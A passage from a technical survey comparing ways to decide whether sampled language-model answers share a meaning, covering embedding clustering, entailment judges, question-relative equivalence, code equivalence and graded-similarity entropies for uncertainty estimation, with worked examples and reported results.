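which is close to 1 when the answer sits well inside its cluster; an answer on its own scores 0. The program keeps the number of clusters with the highest average score. In the example, two clusters score 0.53, three score 0.29 and four score 0.23, so it correctly picks two. However, the score needs at least two clusters to compare. A program that relies on it alone will therefore split a set of samples that all agree, which matters little for choosing a reply but is serious for measuring uncertainty.

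DBSCAN clusters answers by density. An answer is a core point if enough answers, including itself, lie within a set distance. DBSCAN joins neighbouring core points into clusters, adds any answers close to them, and labels the rest as noise. With a distance of 0.21 and a minimum of two answers, it finds a cluster for each city in the example. With a minimum of three, it finds only the Paris cluster and labels both Rome answers as noise. A meaning that occurs twice in a sample of ten is a real minority, so the minimum has to be very low. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* uses DBSCAN on embeddings as a baseline and warns that similarity is only a proxy for having the same meaning.

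### Choosing the cutoff

Embedding similarity has a cutoff that people can tune to their task. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) computes semantic entropy for answers in several languages using LaBSE, an encoder that places sentences from different languages in the same space. Native speakers helped set the similarity cutoff of 0.75.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) uses different similarity cutoffs depending on whether the answers overlap in wording. Its program merges two short answers at a similarity of only 0.55 if they have the same stem, like "modern" and "modernism", or if one contains the other, like "keyboard" and "keyboard and mouse". The similarity check is meant to keep "red" apart from "red herring". Answers with no words in common must reach 0.85.

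These numbers do not carry over to other encoders. Hongliu Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, measured cosine similarities for sentence pairs that people had rated very dissimilar. Most encoders scored them between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family scored them between 0.6 and 1. A cutoff of 0.75 that suits LaBSE could merge unrelated sentences under E5.

The best cutoff also varies by dataset. Cao and colleagues tried cutoffs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 with MPNet, an open sentence encoder. For answers from five Qwen models, 0.6 worked best on TriviaQA, while 0.4 was best or tied for best on Natural Questions. The cutoff therefore needs to be tuned for each dataset, which usually requires answers that someone has already marked as right or wrong.

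### Embeddings in place of entailment

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct substitution, replacing only the entailment step and keeping the entropy calculation, including the token probabilities. Like Kuhn and colleagues' algorithm, the method puts the question in front of each answer, but it then encodes the combined text with SimCSE. It runs without an NLI model but still depends on entailment data, because this version of SimCSE was trained on labelled NLI pairs.

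The program then applies K-medoids, which builds each cluster around one of the actual answers, its medoid. A person can read the medoids to see what the clusters mean and measure how tight each one is, which Raveendran and colleagues consider an advantage over the bare label from an NLI model. To choose the number of clusters K, the program starts from the Davies–Bouldin index,

DB = (1/K) Σᵢ maxⱼ≠ᵢ (Sᵢ + Sⱼ) / Mᵢⱼ,

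where Sᵢ is the spread of cluster i and Mᵢⱼ is the distance between clusters i and j. Low values mean tight clusters that lie far apart. The program rejects any grouping with a cluster whose members lie too far from their medoid on average, and stops adding clusters once the index barely improves.

The search starts at K = 2 and allows a single cluster only if the embeddings are practically identical. Ten different wordings of "Paris" would therefore end up in at least two clusters. This affects short answers less because the program removes articles and capitalization before encoding.

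Raveendran and colleagues tested embedding semantic entropy on the five datasets that Farquhar and colleagues used, with ten samples per question from each of four models: Falcon 7B, two versions of LLaMA 2 7B, and Gemma 7B. The baselines were semantic entropy with DeBERTa, its discrete version, entropy over token sequences, P(True), embedding regression and a graded method called kernel language entropy. Embedding semantic entropy had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. When they used the scores to discard uncertain answers, it had the best or joint best result in 13.

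The margins are small. Averaged over the 20 combinations, the AUROC is 0.791 with embeddings and 0.786 with entailment, and the individual figures have standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04. Raveendran and colleagues also tuned two settings for each model and dataset to maximise AUROC, which requires correctness labels; ordinary semantic entropy does not. Their results are good evidence that embeddings can match a DeBERTa judge on short answers, but not that embeddings are better. Another method had the highest AUROC in five combinations, three of them on SVAMP, the set of arithmetic problems, where answers often differ only in a number.

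Cao and colleagues found a clearer advantage for entailment. Their method turns each cluster into an option in a multiple-choice question, gives the question to the same model, and uses the probability of each option as the confidence in that answer. If two options mean the same thing, the model splits the probability between them, so the score depends heavily on good clusters. The best embedding set-up came within half a point of entailment for all seven models on TriviaQA, but entailment beat the best of 21 embedding set-ups by 1.2 to 2.1 points on Natural Questions.

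The weakest set-ups used K-means, which divides the answers to every question into a number of clusters fixed in advance, in this case two, three or four. With Qwen2.5 32B on Natural Questions, K-means scored between 0.720 and 0.734, compared with 0.741 for no clustering and 0.850 for entailment.

Gautam and colleagues compared entailment with embedding similarity on 451 questions about radiology scans and 500 about endoscopy images. They sampled answers from three models that accept images, using four prompts that asked for different kinds of answers, from a bare label to one full sentence. They clustered each set of answers twice, once by mutual entailment and once by linking answers whose embedding similarity was above a cutoff, then computed semantic entropy and two related scores.

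With semantic entropy, entailment gave the higher AUROC in 35 of 48 comparisons. Embeddings did better in 7 of the 12 comparisons on bare labels but in none of the 12 on one-sentence answers. Results also varied with the model that produced the answers, and entailment did better in all 16 comparisons for LLaVA-Med. The test somewhat favored embeddings, because Gautam and colleagues tuned the embedding similarity cutoff for AUROC but did not tune the NLI model. They recommend embeddings for short labels and entailment for wordier answers.

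### Voting on whole solutions

That advice is compatible with the claim that embeddings handle long answers well, because the "long" answers in the medical test were single sentences, which an NLI model can process easily. Embeddings are more useful when each answer is a page of working or a summary, because two answers of that length are unlikely to entail each other.

Embedding-Based Agreement, the method in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, applies voting to such texts. It encodes each response as a vector, clusters the vectors by average linkage, and chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score. It then returns the response in the largest cluster that is closest to the centroid, the average of that cluster's vectors. The main tests used answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and an encoder with 8 billion parameters. This encoder is far larger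 than DeBERTa, so a single pass takes more compute.

| Task | Model | One random response | Embedding-Based Agreement, 256 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (HumanEval), % correct | Llama | 66.0 | 70.1 |
| | Qwen | 83.5 | 88.1 |
| Maths (MATH500), % correct | Llama | 52.8 | 63.9 |
| | Qwen | 84.5 | 89.9 |
| News summaries, word overlap with a reference | Llama | 29.2 | 30.0 |
| | Qwen | 27.8 | 28.2 |

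The gains are substantial for maths and code but slight for summaries. With a larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, voting on summaries produced no gain.

The baselines were a random choice, universal self-consistency, where the model chooses among its responses, and self-certainty, which scores each response by the model's token probabilities. With only four responses, universal self-consistency was ahead for Llama on code and for Qwen on maths. It levelled off or got worse as the number of responses grew, and eventually they no longer fitted in the prompt. Self-certainty fell from 55.0% at 16 responses to 51.7% at 256 for Llama on maths. Embedding-Based Agreement mostly kept improving or held steady.

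Exact matching did even better where it was possible. On the maths problems with 256 Llama responses, an ordinary vote on the extracted final answers reached 71.9%, compared with 69.2% for embedding those answers and 63.9% for embedding the whole solutions. Two solutions can arrive at the same number by different routes, and their embeddings reflect that difference. With four responses, embedding the final answers did better than the vote, at 60.1% against 58.2%, probably because a vote among so few often ends in a tie.

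It is unclear how much the clusters contribute. A simpler rule ignores them and returns the response closest to the centroid of all the responses. For Llama on maths, this did just as well (63.9%), but for Qwen it reached only 85.3%, against 89.9% with clusters. Returning the farthest of 256 responses did much worse for both models, with 30.0% for Llama and 74.7% for Qwen. Distance in the embedding space is therefore a useful guide to which responses to avoid, even if the space does not divide neatly into meanings.

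### Same topic, different answer

Critics of embeddings object that encoders mainly capture a text's topic. Two answers to the same question share a topic and may differ only in a name, a number or the word "not". For example, Hoche and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.91 between contradictory answers. Such high scores are a problem only when some contradictions score higher than some paraphrases, because otherwise a strict enough cutoff would separate the two.

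Hongliu Cao found that encoders often place a sentence closer to its negation than to its paraphrase. In one test, which used the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", the negation was closer to the headline than the paraphrase was for eight of nine encoders, and the ninth gave a tie. In a larger test, eight recent encoders had to pick the paraphrase of a sentence over its simple negation, and succeeded 77% of the time on average. A harder benchmark combines negation with antonyms and offers three candidates, so guessing gives 33%. The same eight encoders averaged 59% on it, while all-mpnet-base-v2, an older and widely used sentence encoder, scored 31%.

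Encoders can place contradictory answers close together partly because developers want them to match human similarity ratings, which can be fairly high even when two answers differ in an important way. On the standard scale, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a pair scores 0.6 if it is roughly equivalent but differs in some important information. *Sentence Smith* (2025), which tests encoders on small controlled edits, found that negation caused errors in 29% of cases, compared with about 9% when the edit replaced a word with a more general one.

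Length can make the problem worse. An encoder can accept a long answer, but a single decisive word may barely change the answer's vector. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two versions of a long sentence about grants, one with "may" and the other with "may very well". Their cosine similarity under the encoder SONAR is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

The simplest remedy is to add the question to each answer before embedding it, but the results are mixed. When Gautam and colleagues computed semantic entropy from embeddings, putting the question in front of each answer raised the AUROC in 16 of 24 comparisons. The AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.707 for Med-Gemma's short phrases about endoscopy images, but fell from 0.778 to 0.651 for Qwen2.5-VL's bare labels on radiology scans. Gautam and colleagues explain that the question can clarify a bare "yes", but that it also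 makes all the vectors more alike because every answer then begins with the same long text. They expect this to do harm mainly with wordy answers, yet the largest drop was on bare labels, and the results depended more on which model wrote the answers. The gain was more reliable for the encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained to compare answers, though its AUROC rose only from 0.742 to 0.759.

A better encoder helps more, but a larger model doesn't guarantee a better encoder. On the benchmark with negation and antonyms, Hongliu Cao measured 82% for an encoder built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and 59% for one built on Mistral 7B. Cao also corrected existing encoders without retraining them, by giving more weight to the vector dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations. With 200 training examples, this raised the average of the eight encoders from 59% to 74%. A similar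 correction for simple negation lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings by about one point.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) goes further and trains MPNet itself on contrasting sentences written by a language model, so that the embeddings of negated and hedged statements move away from those of plain ones. These corrections target negation, but sampled answers to factual questions more often disagree about a name, a date or a quantity. An encoder can learn those differences only from examples that contain them.

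## The case for judging sameness relative to the question

Suppose someone asks a model who wrote *The Origin of Species*. One sampled answer is "Charles Darwin" and another is a full sentence that names him and says he published the book in 1859. The person who asked would count these as the same reply. Mutual entailment separates them because the short answer doesn't imply the date. A sentence encoder has the opposite problem, because replacing Darwin with Alfred Wallace in the long answer would hardly change its vector. Hoche and colleagues, who use these examples, argue that neither tool measures the right thing, and that an equivalence judge should test whether two answers reply to the question in the same way and ignore whatever else they contain.

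### What the question divides

Linguists have a way to make this exact. In the partition theory of questions, which *The partition semantics of questions, syntactically* examines, a question divides the possible states of the world into groups, one for each complete answer. "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" puts every state in which Darwin wrote it into one group and every state in which Wallace wrote it into another. The publication date makes no difference to the grouping. If Q(A) is the set of groups that an answer A leaves open, two answers are the same reply when

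Q(A) = Q(B).

Both Darwin answers leave open only the Darwin group, so they match. The Wallace answer leaves open a different group.

This test checks whether two values are equal, so it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, as counting votes requires. It is also coarser than mutual entailment. Two answers that entail each other are true in the same states, so they always leave the same groups open, but answers that leave the same groups open can still differ in side details. The looser entailment rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies also tolerates extra detail, but it is not transitive.

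The definition does not settle how finely a question divides the world. Someone who asks "When did the service launch?" might want a year or a day. *The partition semantics of questions, syntactically* points out that the equivalence of two answers also depends on what the questioner and the answerer both take for granted. "The author of *The Descent of Man*" is the same reply as "Charles Darwin" only for someone who knows that Darwin wrote the book.

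People can apply this kind of test without any theory. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) gave raters a question, a Wikipedia passage, a reference answer and a candidate answer. The raters first said whether the candidate was a completely different answer. If not, they judged whether it could replace the reference for someone asking this question without losing important information or adding anything misleading or superfluous. This test suits grading, where one answer is the standard, but it is not symmetric, because a candidate may add important information and still pass. A program that clusters samples would therefore have to apply it in both directions.

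*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) treats NLI models, language models and embeddings as three ways to supply a relation R between pairs of texts. Its example is "10 cents" and "$0.10", which differ in form but give the same answer. In its framework, R defines the set of meanings. Changing the method used to judge equivalence can therefore change what the entropy measures, as well as how accurately a program computes it.

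### How existing judges score known pairs

Farquhar and colleagues reported that changing the judge made little difference. Hoche and colleagues reply that the choice looked unimportant because none of the available judges suited the task. To support this, they used questions from NQ-Open and answers from Llama 3.1 8B to build sets of answer pairs whose relation they already knew.

For the first set, they took correct answers and had the Llama model replace the key fact with a plausible wrong one, keeping the sentence's structure and style. For another, they paired the shortest and longest correct answers among 20 samples. For a third, they paired a correct sentence with the bare reference answer, such as "Paris". Each of these sets has 1,000 pairs.

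The remaining set tests the answering model's internal state, which some methods use as an embedding that takes no extra computation. Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect sample that end in the same four words. For a question about the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, one sample is "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and the other is the same sentence about Jack Nicholson. Such pairs are rare, so this set has only 491 of them.

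| Pairs | Same reply? | Existing judge | Average score | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | Sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Correct and incorrect answers with the same ending | No | Internal state of the model | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | NLI model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Correct sentence and bare reference | Yes | NLI model | 0.27 | 0.57 |
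| Correct sentence and bare reference | Yes | Sentence encoder | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The last column gives the scores of the encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained. The sentence encoder gives contradictory answers a higher average score (0.91) than matching ones (0.36), so any cutoff low enough to accept a typical matching pair would also accept a typical contradiction.

The evidence against NLI is less complete. Hoche and colleagues tested the NLI model only on pairs that should match, so its low scores show that it splits many equivalent answers, but the test didn't measure how well it recognises different ones. The internal-state result occurs because the method reads the state at the last token, after the model has processed an identical ending, so the shared words dominate the vector.

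### Learning from right and wrong samples

The remedy is an encoder that takes the question and one answer, joined by a separator. It averages all the token vectors and rescales the result to length 1. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of their vectors, as with any other encoder.

The training examples come from the model's own mistakes. Hoche and colleagues took 3,160 NQ-Open questions and sampled ten answers to each from Llama 3.1 8B. A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, compared every answer with the reference and labelled it correct or incorrect. A question was useful if it had at least two correct answers and one incorrect answer, which left 1,720. From each of these, the program draws a triplet: a correct answer as the anchor a, another correct answer p, and an incorrect answer n. Training then minimises the average of

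max(0, cos(a, n) − cos(a, p) + 0.2).

Suppose the anchor a is "Charles Darwin", the correct answer p is the long sentence about Darwin, and the incorrect answer n is the same sentence with Wallace's name. If cos(a, p) is 0.75 and cos(a, n) is 0.70, the loss is 0.15. It reaches zero once cos(a, p) exceeds cos(a, n) by at least the margin, 0.2. All three texts concern the same book, so the encoder cannot reduce the loss by recognising the topic.

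Incorrect answers to the same question turned out to be essential. In the following comparison, the aggregation rule is an entropy computed from the cosine similarities, without clusters.

| Training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.679 |
| Pairs of correct answers only | 0.650 |
| Correct answers, with answers to other questions as negatives | 0.705 |
| Correct answers, with incorrect answers to the same question as negatives | 0.759 |

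Training only on pairs of correct answers made the encoder worse. The choice of starting encoder made little difference, as all six scored between 0.750 and 0.759 after training.

The lengths of the token vectors also give direct evidence that the trained encoder concentrates on the fact in dispute, because a token with a longer vector has more influence on the average. In 232 correct answers to TriviaQA questions, the most influential token fell within the reference answer 72% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a randomly chosen token. The encoder had received no labels for individual tokens.

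The program puts two answers in the same cluster if their similarity exceeds 0.5. The training objective does not justify this cutoff, because it constrains only the gap between two similarities. For example, a correct pair at 0.9 and an incorrect pair at 0.7 give zero loss, but the program would group the answers in both pairs. Raising the cutoff improved the average AUROC for discrete semantic entropy from 0.656 at 0.3 to 0.724 at 0.5 and 0.751 at 0.7, the highest cutoff tried. Hoche and colleagues kept 0.5 for their main results to avoid tuning the method on the test questions.

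### The results on 18 combinations

Hoche and colleagues tested the encoder on three text models and three models that accept images, each on three datasets. None of these models or datasets had contributed training data. For each question they drew 20 answers at temperature 1, without restricting length or form. They then replaced only the judge in seven published uncertainty scores. The new judge gave the higher AUROC in 120 of 126 comparisons, which covered each score on all 18 combinations of model and dataset.

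| Aggregation rule | Original judge | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Kernel-based entropy (two versions) | 0.677 and 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Entropy of the cosine similarities | 0.679 | 0.759 |

The trained encoder also keeps the speed of an ordinary sentence encoder, at about 0.03 seconds per question.

Three of the six failures came from kernel-based scores on ADVQA, a set of adversarial questions about images, and the other three came from a score that uses token probabilities from a single answer. None of the six involved clusters. Both versions of semantic entropy improved in all 18 combinations, although the gain was below 0.01 for two of the models on ADVQA, well within the margin of error.

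The gains varied widely across datasets. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.577 to 0.840 on TriviaQA and from 0.488 to 0.719 on WebQuestions, but only from 0.637 to 0.666 on ADVQA. The largest gains came where the original method was close to guessing. An AUROC of 0.488 is far below the average of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported in 2024. Differences in set-up probably explain much of that gap. Farquhar and colleagues asked for one brief sentence and mostly used GPT-3.5 as the judge, while Hoche and colleagues let answers vary in length, which makes entailment harder to judge, and used a DeBERTa model. Their results are strong evidence against using that model to judge answers of mixed length. They did not test a prompted language model as a judge, so it remains unknown whether the trained encoder would beat one.

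Including the question accounts for only about 0.017 of the total improvement of 0.080 over the untrained encoder, and Hoche and colleagues call it a secondary part of the gain. Most of the improvement comes from learning which differences matter among answers to the same question. An encoder can also often do without the question when the answer is a full sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris", which restates most of it, but not when the answer is a bare "yes" or "1998".

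### Do all correct answers share one meaning?

The training method treats a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question as different in meaning, and two correct answers as the same in meaning. The first rule is safe, since the same reply cannot be both right and wrong. The second is an assumption that fails whenever a question has several correct answers. "Saturn" and "Jupiter" are both correct replies to "Name a planet with rings", but they differ in meaning. "Who played the Joker?" has the same problem if it doesn't name the film, since Ledger and Nicholson both did. A triplet from such a question trains the encoder to merge answers that should be counted separately in a vote.

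The two Darwin answers are a milder case, because they name the same author and the rule gives the right result for this question. But suppose another sample named Darwin and gave the year as 1869. A grader who checked only the author would mark it correct, and training on that label would teach the encoder to ignore the date. Judging relative to the question requires this, but it causes a problem if the program returns a whole sentence from the winning cluster, because the sentence may include a date that none of the votes for the author support.

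Pairs of incorrect answers never appear in a triplet, because two answers can be wrong in different ways. An encoder might therefore learn to group correct answers and scatter incorrect ones, which would raise the AUROC but make the clusters useless for detecting a repeated mistake. Hoche and colleagues argue that the encoder learns agreement rather than truth, and they give one example. Two wordings of the claim that Paris is the capital of France have a similarity of 0.975, and the same two wordings with Madrid have a similarity of 0.980. This is reassuring, but one example is little evidence, and it doesn't test whether the encoder separates two different errors, such as Madrid and Rome.

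Hoche and colleagues accurately describe their training as free of annotations of meaning, since nobody labelled pairs of answers as the same or different. The training still needed a reference answer for every question and a 32-billion-parameter model to grade 31,600 samples. The encoder needs this work only once, and it transferred to other models and even to questions about images. However, all six test sets contain questions with short factual answers. Advice and summaries usually have no reference that makes one response correct and another incorrect, so the method has no obvious source of triplets for them.

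### Asking a language model

A prompted language model can compare answers without any new training. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 this way, and later projects have changed both the model and the question it is given.

One option is to keep the two-way entailment test. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* does this with a prompt that includes the original question, as the GPT-3.5 prompt does. *VISTA* relaxes the test to cover only the core claim, and its prompt omits the original question, mentioning only that both responses answer the same one. This omission matters little for *VISTA*'s long image descriptions but would be a problem for bare answers.

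*VISTA* also tried three models as the judge. The number of suspicious cases, 142 in the main analysis, varied by fewer than ten, and at least nine of the top ten stayed the same. But this is an easy test of a judge. In 96% of the flagged cases, all of a model's responses fell into a single cluster, so the judge only had to recognise near-unanimous agreement.

The alternative is to ask a model directly whether two responses give the same answer to the question, as Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) do in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*. They compare the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" with a cutoff of one half. Their system has several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on the same data with different settings. Two answers count as having the same meaning only if they pass this test with every adapter, which makes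 false merges less likely but false splits more likely. The same adapters also generate the answers, so the system doesn't need a separate judge, but a confusion between two terms could affect both steps.

The direct question takes half as many calls as the entailment test. It also fits the goal better, because a model that takes "entails" literally will put the two Darwin answers in separate clusters. However, requiring entailment in both directions makes the result symmetric by design, whereas a model may answer the direct question differently when the two answers are swapped, and checking for this takes a second call. The two entailment verdicts also show whether one answer is merely more specific than the other, which a single "no" does not.

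A program can also ask a model for all the clusters at once. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), one prompt contains the question and every response, and the model returns a list of cluster numbers. In the prompt's example, two responses name Paris and one names Berlin, so the correct output is 0, 0, 1. Each response gets one number, so the clusters cannot overlap or violate transitivity. But the program has no pairwise verdicts to check, and one badly formed list affects every answer to the question.

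The same prompt includes an instruction to ignore expressions of doubt, so the model groups "I guess Paris is the capital of France" with "Paris is the capital of France." This is the right choice for counting votes, but an answering model could write "I guess" before the same answer in every sample and still get an entropy of zero.

*Calibrated?* uses a single prompt for medical answers and argues that semantic entropy needs a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one. That is true only if the judge applies the same standard to every question. Suppose four of ten answers recommend one drug, three recommend another drug of the same class, and three recommend a drug of a different class. Grouping by drug gives an entropy of 1.09, while grouping by class gives 0.61. Both groupings are reasonable, but a judge that switched between them would make some questions look more uncertain than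 others just because it grouped their answers more finely. A written instruction about the level of detail can reduce this risk if its rules are consistent.

### Equality by calculation

For some questions, a program can determine whether two answers are the same. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, which pools answers from several models, uses only such questions, taken from maths and multiple-choice tests. It uses the same clusters to find the majority answer and to calculate the entropy of the answers. The program grades the majority answer against the reference with the same check it used for clustering, so both steps apply the same standard. With free text, one model may cluster the answers while another grades them by a stricter or looser rule.

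Comparing answers by mathematical equality is a pure case of judging sameness relative to the question. It puts "1/2" and "0.5" in the same cluster and ignores the reasoning, because the question asked only for a number. Exact equality is also transitive, which a rounding tolerance would break. If numbers within 0.01 count as equal, 0.49 matches 0.50 and 0.50 matches 0.51, but 0.49 does not match 0.51.

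Computer programs are harder to compare. Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every valid input, however different their code. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide this for all pairs of programs. Running both programs on test inputs gives a partial check. A difference in output proves that they are not equivalent, but if all the outputs match, the programs may still differ on an untested input. Grouping programs by their outputs can therefore cause false merges, but hardly any false splits.

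### Functional entropy

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, looked for an alternative to running code when that is impractical. They prompt a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare two programs and reply "Equivalent" or "Not Equivalent" without running either. They then cluster the programs and calculate entropy in the same way as discrete semantic entropy.

They tested it on 1,711 problems: 1,055 in Python, 386 in Java and 270 in SQL. Five models from OpenAI and Google each wrote one main solution and ten further samples. A Python or Java solution counted as correct if it passed all the tests, and an SQL query if its output matched a reference query's.

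With a DeBERTa model as the judge, over 80% of the Python and SQL problems had all 11 programs in a single cluster. NLI models tend to make false splits on ordinary answers, but here the model made many false merges. Programs that solve the same problem share much of their text, and a model trained on pairs of English sentences has little basis for detecting that one changed symbol alters the result. When all the programs for a problem fall into one cluster, the entropy is zero whether the code is correct or not, so the score cannot separate correct from incorrect code among these problems.

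| Language | AUROC with NLI clusters | AUROC with functional clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.50–0.53, with one exception at 0.74 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Java | 0.48–0.56 | 0.62–0.70 |
| SQL | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 |

The ranges cover the five models and two scores, entropy and the number of clusters. The comparison changes the judge but keeps the aggregation rules, so it supports Hoche and colleagues' claim that the judge can be what limits performance. The NLI model's verdicts still contained some information. A score that averaged its probabilities of non-contradiction, instead of forming clusters, reached 0.70 to 0.71 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL.

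Bouchard and colleagues then ran the code to check the judge. In Python, for the strongest and the weakest of the models they chose, 96.1% of the clusters with more than one program contained only programs with identical test outputs. For SQL the figures were 96.7% and 93.1%, but they could compare only whether each query passed or failed, and two failing queries may fail in different ways. False merges were therefore uncommon, as far as the tests could detect.

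False splits were more frequent. Among Python programs with identical outputs, the judge placed 10.3% outside the main cluster for the stronger model and 17.9% for the weaker one. For correct SQL queries, the figures were 45.1% and 42.4%. These are upper bounds, because some of the separated programs may differ on inputs outside the tests. The wording of the prompts may also contribute, since the SQL prompt defines two queries as equivalent only if they return the same result on every valid database, whereas the Python prompt allows minor differences in how programs handle unusual inputs. That leniency risks grouping passing programs with failing ones, because the handling of unusual inputs often determines whether a program passes every test.

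The judge receives the two programs but not the problem they are meant to solve, so it has to infer which inputs are valid. Two sorting functions that differ only on an empty list are equivalent only if the problem rules out empty lists. Adding the problem statement to the prompt would bring the test closer to judging sameness relative to the question.

A cheaper judge was often good enough. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the AUROC by less than 0.02, while GPT-4o-mini lowered it by up to 0.07. The cost of judging depends on which model generated the code. Ten Python samples from GPT-4o cost 3.6 cents per problem, and judging them added 0.2 to 1 cent. Samples from the much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cost about 0.5 cents, and judging them cost more, at 0.9 to 5 cents.

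Bouchard and colleagues recommend running the code whenever good tests and a safe place to run them are available. Their judge is for the remaining cases, such as a query on a private database or a program whose dependencies are missing. Having a model write the tests could be a compromise, but its tests may miss the same cases as its solutions. They also suggest combining the two methods, with the language model proposing clusters and tests run only on pairs where the model's judgment is uncertain.

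## The case for keeping graded similarity instead of separate clusters

A clustering program must judge every pair of answers it compares as either the same in meaning or different. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) argue in *Generating with Confidence* that sameness of meaning is rarely so clear-cut. Asked which city had Zeus as its patron god, a model might answer "Olympia" in one sample and "Greece" in another. These answers differ, but they don't conflict the way "Olympia" and "Corinth" do. The program must either merge them, which hides the difference, or split them, which treats them as if they conflicted.

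Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, also criticize semantic entropy because it gives two models the same score when each produces three clusters of matching sizes, even if one model's clusters are closely related in meaning and the other's have nothing in common.

The problem grows with longer answers, which more often differ in some detail. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found a correlation of 0.83 between average answer length and the number of clusters for Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD. Once each of ten answers has its own cluster, discrete semantic entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, whether the answers are near-paraphrases or unrelated guesses. All three groups of researchers therefore compute a score directly from the similarities.

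### Similarity graphs

Lin and colleagues treat each sampled answer as a node in a graph and link every pair with a weight between 0 and 1. In their best version, the weight is an NLI model's probability of entailment, averaged over the two directions.

Suppose a model gives three answers to "When did the service launch?", and take these weights as given:

| | 1 October 1998 | 1998 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
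| 1 October 1998 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1998 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2003 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The degree of an answer is the sum of its row: 1.8, 1.8 and 1. Dividing by the number of answers, m, gives a confidence for each one: 0.60, 0.60 and 0.33. The uncertainty for the whole question is the average dissimilarity over the table,

U = 1 − (Σ Dᵢᵢ)/m²,

where Dᵢᵢ is the degree of answer i. Here it is 1 − 4.6/9 = 0.49.

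A second score estimates the number of meanings without forming clusters. It uses the normalised graph Laplacian,

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2),

where W is the table, D holds the degrees on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. The score depends on the eigenvalues of L. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.) If every weight is 0 or 1, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of connected groups. For graded weights, Lin and colleagues add up max(0, 1 − λ) over all eigenvalues λ. The example has eigenvalues 0, 0 and 0.89, so the score is 1 + 1 + 0.11 = 2.11, or slightly more than two meanings. A hard cut would give either two or three.

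Their third score, eccentricity, uses the Laplacian's eigenvectors as coordinates and measures how far the answers lie from their centre.

In their tests, the similarity measure mattered more than the choice among these three scores. Entailment probabilities worked better than the absence of contradiction. For example, a model asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating gave ten mostly poor answers, including "There's no cure" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Few of them contradicted each other, so the contradiction-based score wrongly showed low uncertainty.

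### Von Neumann entropy

Kernel Language Entropy (KLE), the method of Nikitin and colleagues, borrows a formula from quantum physics. Let K be a symmetric matrix of similarities with no negative eigenvalues, scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1. Its von Neumann entropy is

VNE(K) = −Tr(K ln K) = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ,

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K. It is the ordinary entropy formula with eigenvalues in place of probabilities.

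Dividing the launch-date table by 3 gives a suitable matrix. Its eigenvalues are

(1 + 0.8)/3 = 0.600, (1 − 0.8)/3 = 0.067 and 1/3 = 0.333.

The largest reflects what the two 1998 answers share, the smallest reflects the difference between them, and the remaining one belongs to 2003. The entropy is therefore

0.306 + 0.181 + 0.366 = 0.853.

Clustering gives 0.64 if the two 1998 answers share a cluster and 1.10 if they don't. The next table varies their similarity and compares the two approaches, with a clustering cutoff of 0.75:

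| Similarity of the 1998 answers | Entropy from hard clusters | Von Neumann entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The clustered score falls by almost half between 0.74 and 0.76, a difference well within the noise of any judge, while the graded score hardly changes.

The two scores agree at the extremes, and Nikitin and colleagues prove more generally that semantic entropy with hard clusters is a special case of KLE. In the matrix that shows this, each cluster has its own block, and all entries outside the blocks are zero. For a cluster of m answers with total probability p, every entry in the block is p/m. Each block then has a single non-zero eigenvalue, p, so the von Neumann entropy equals the semantic entropy.

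### Building the kernel

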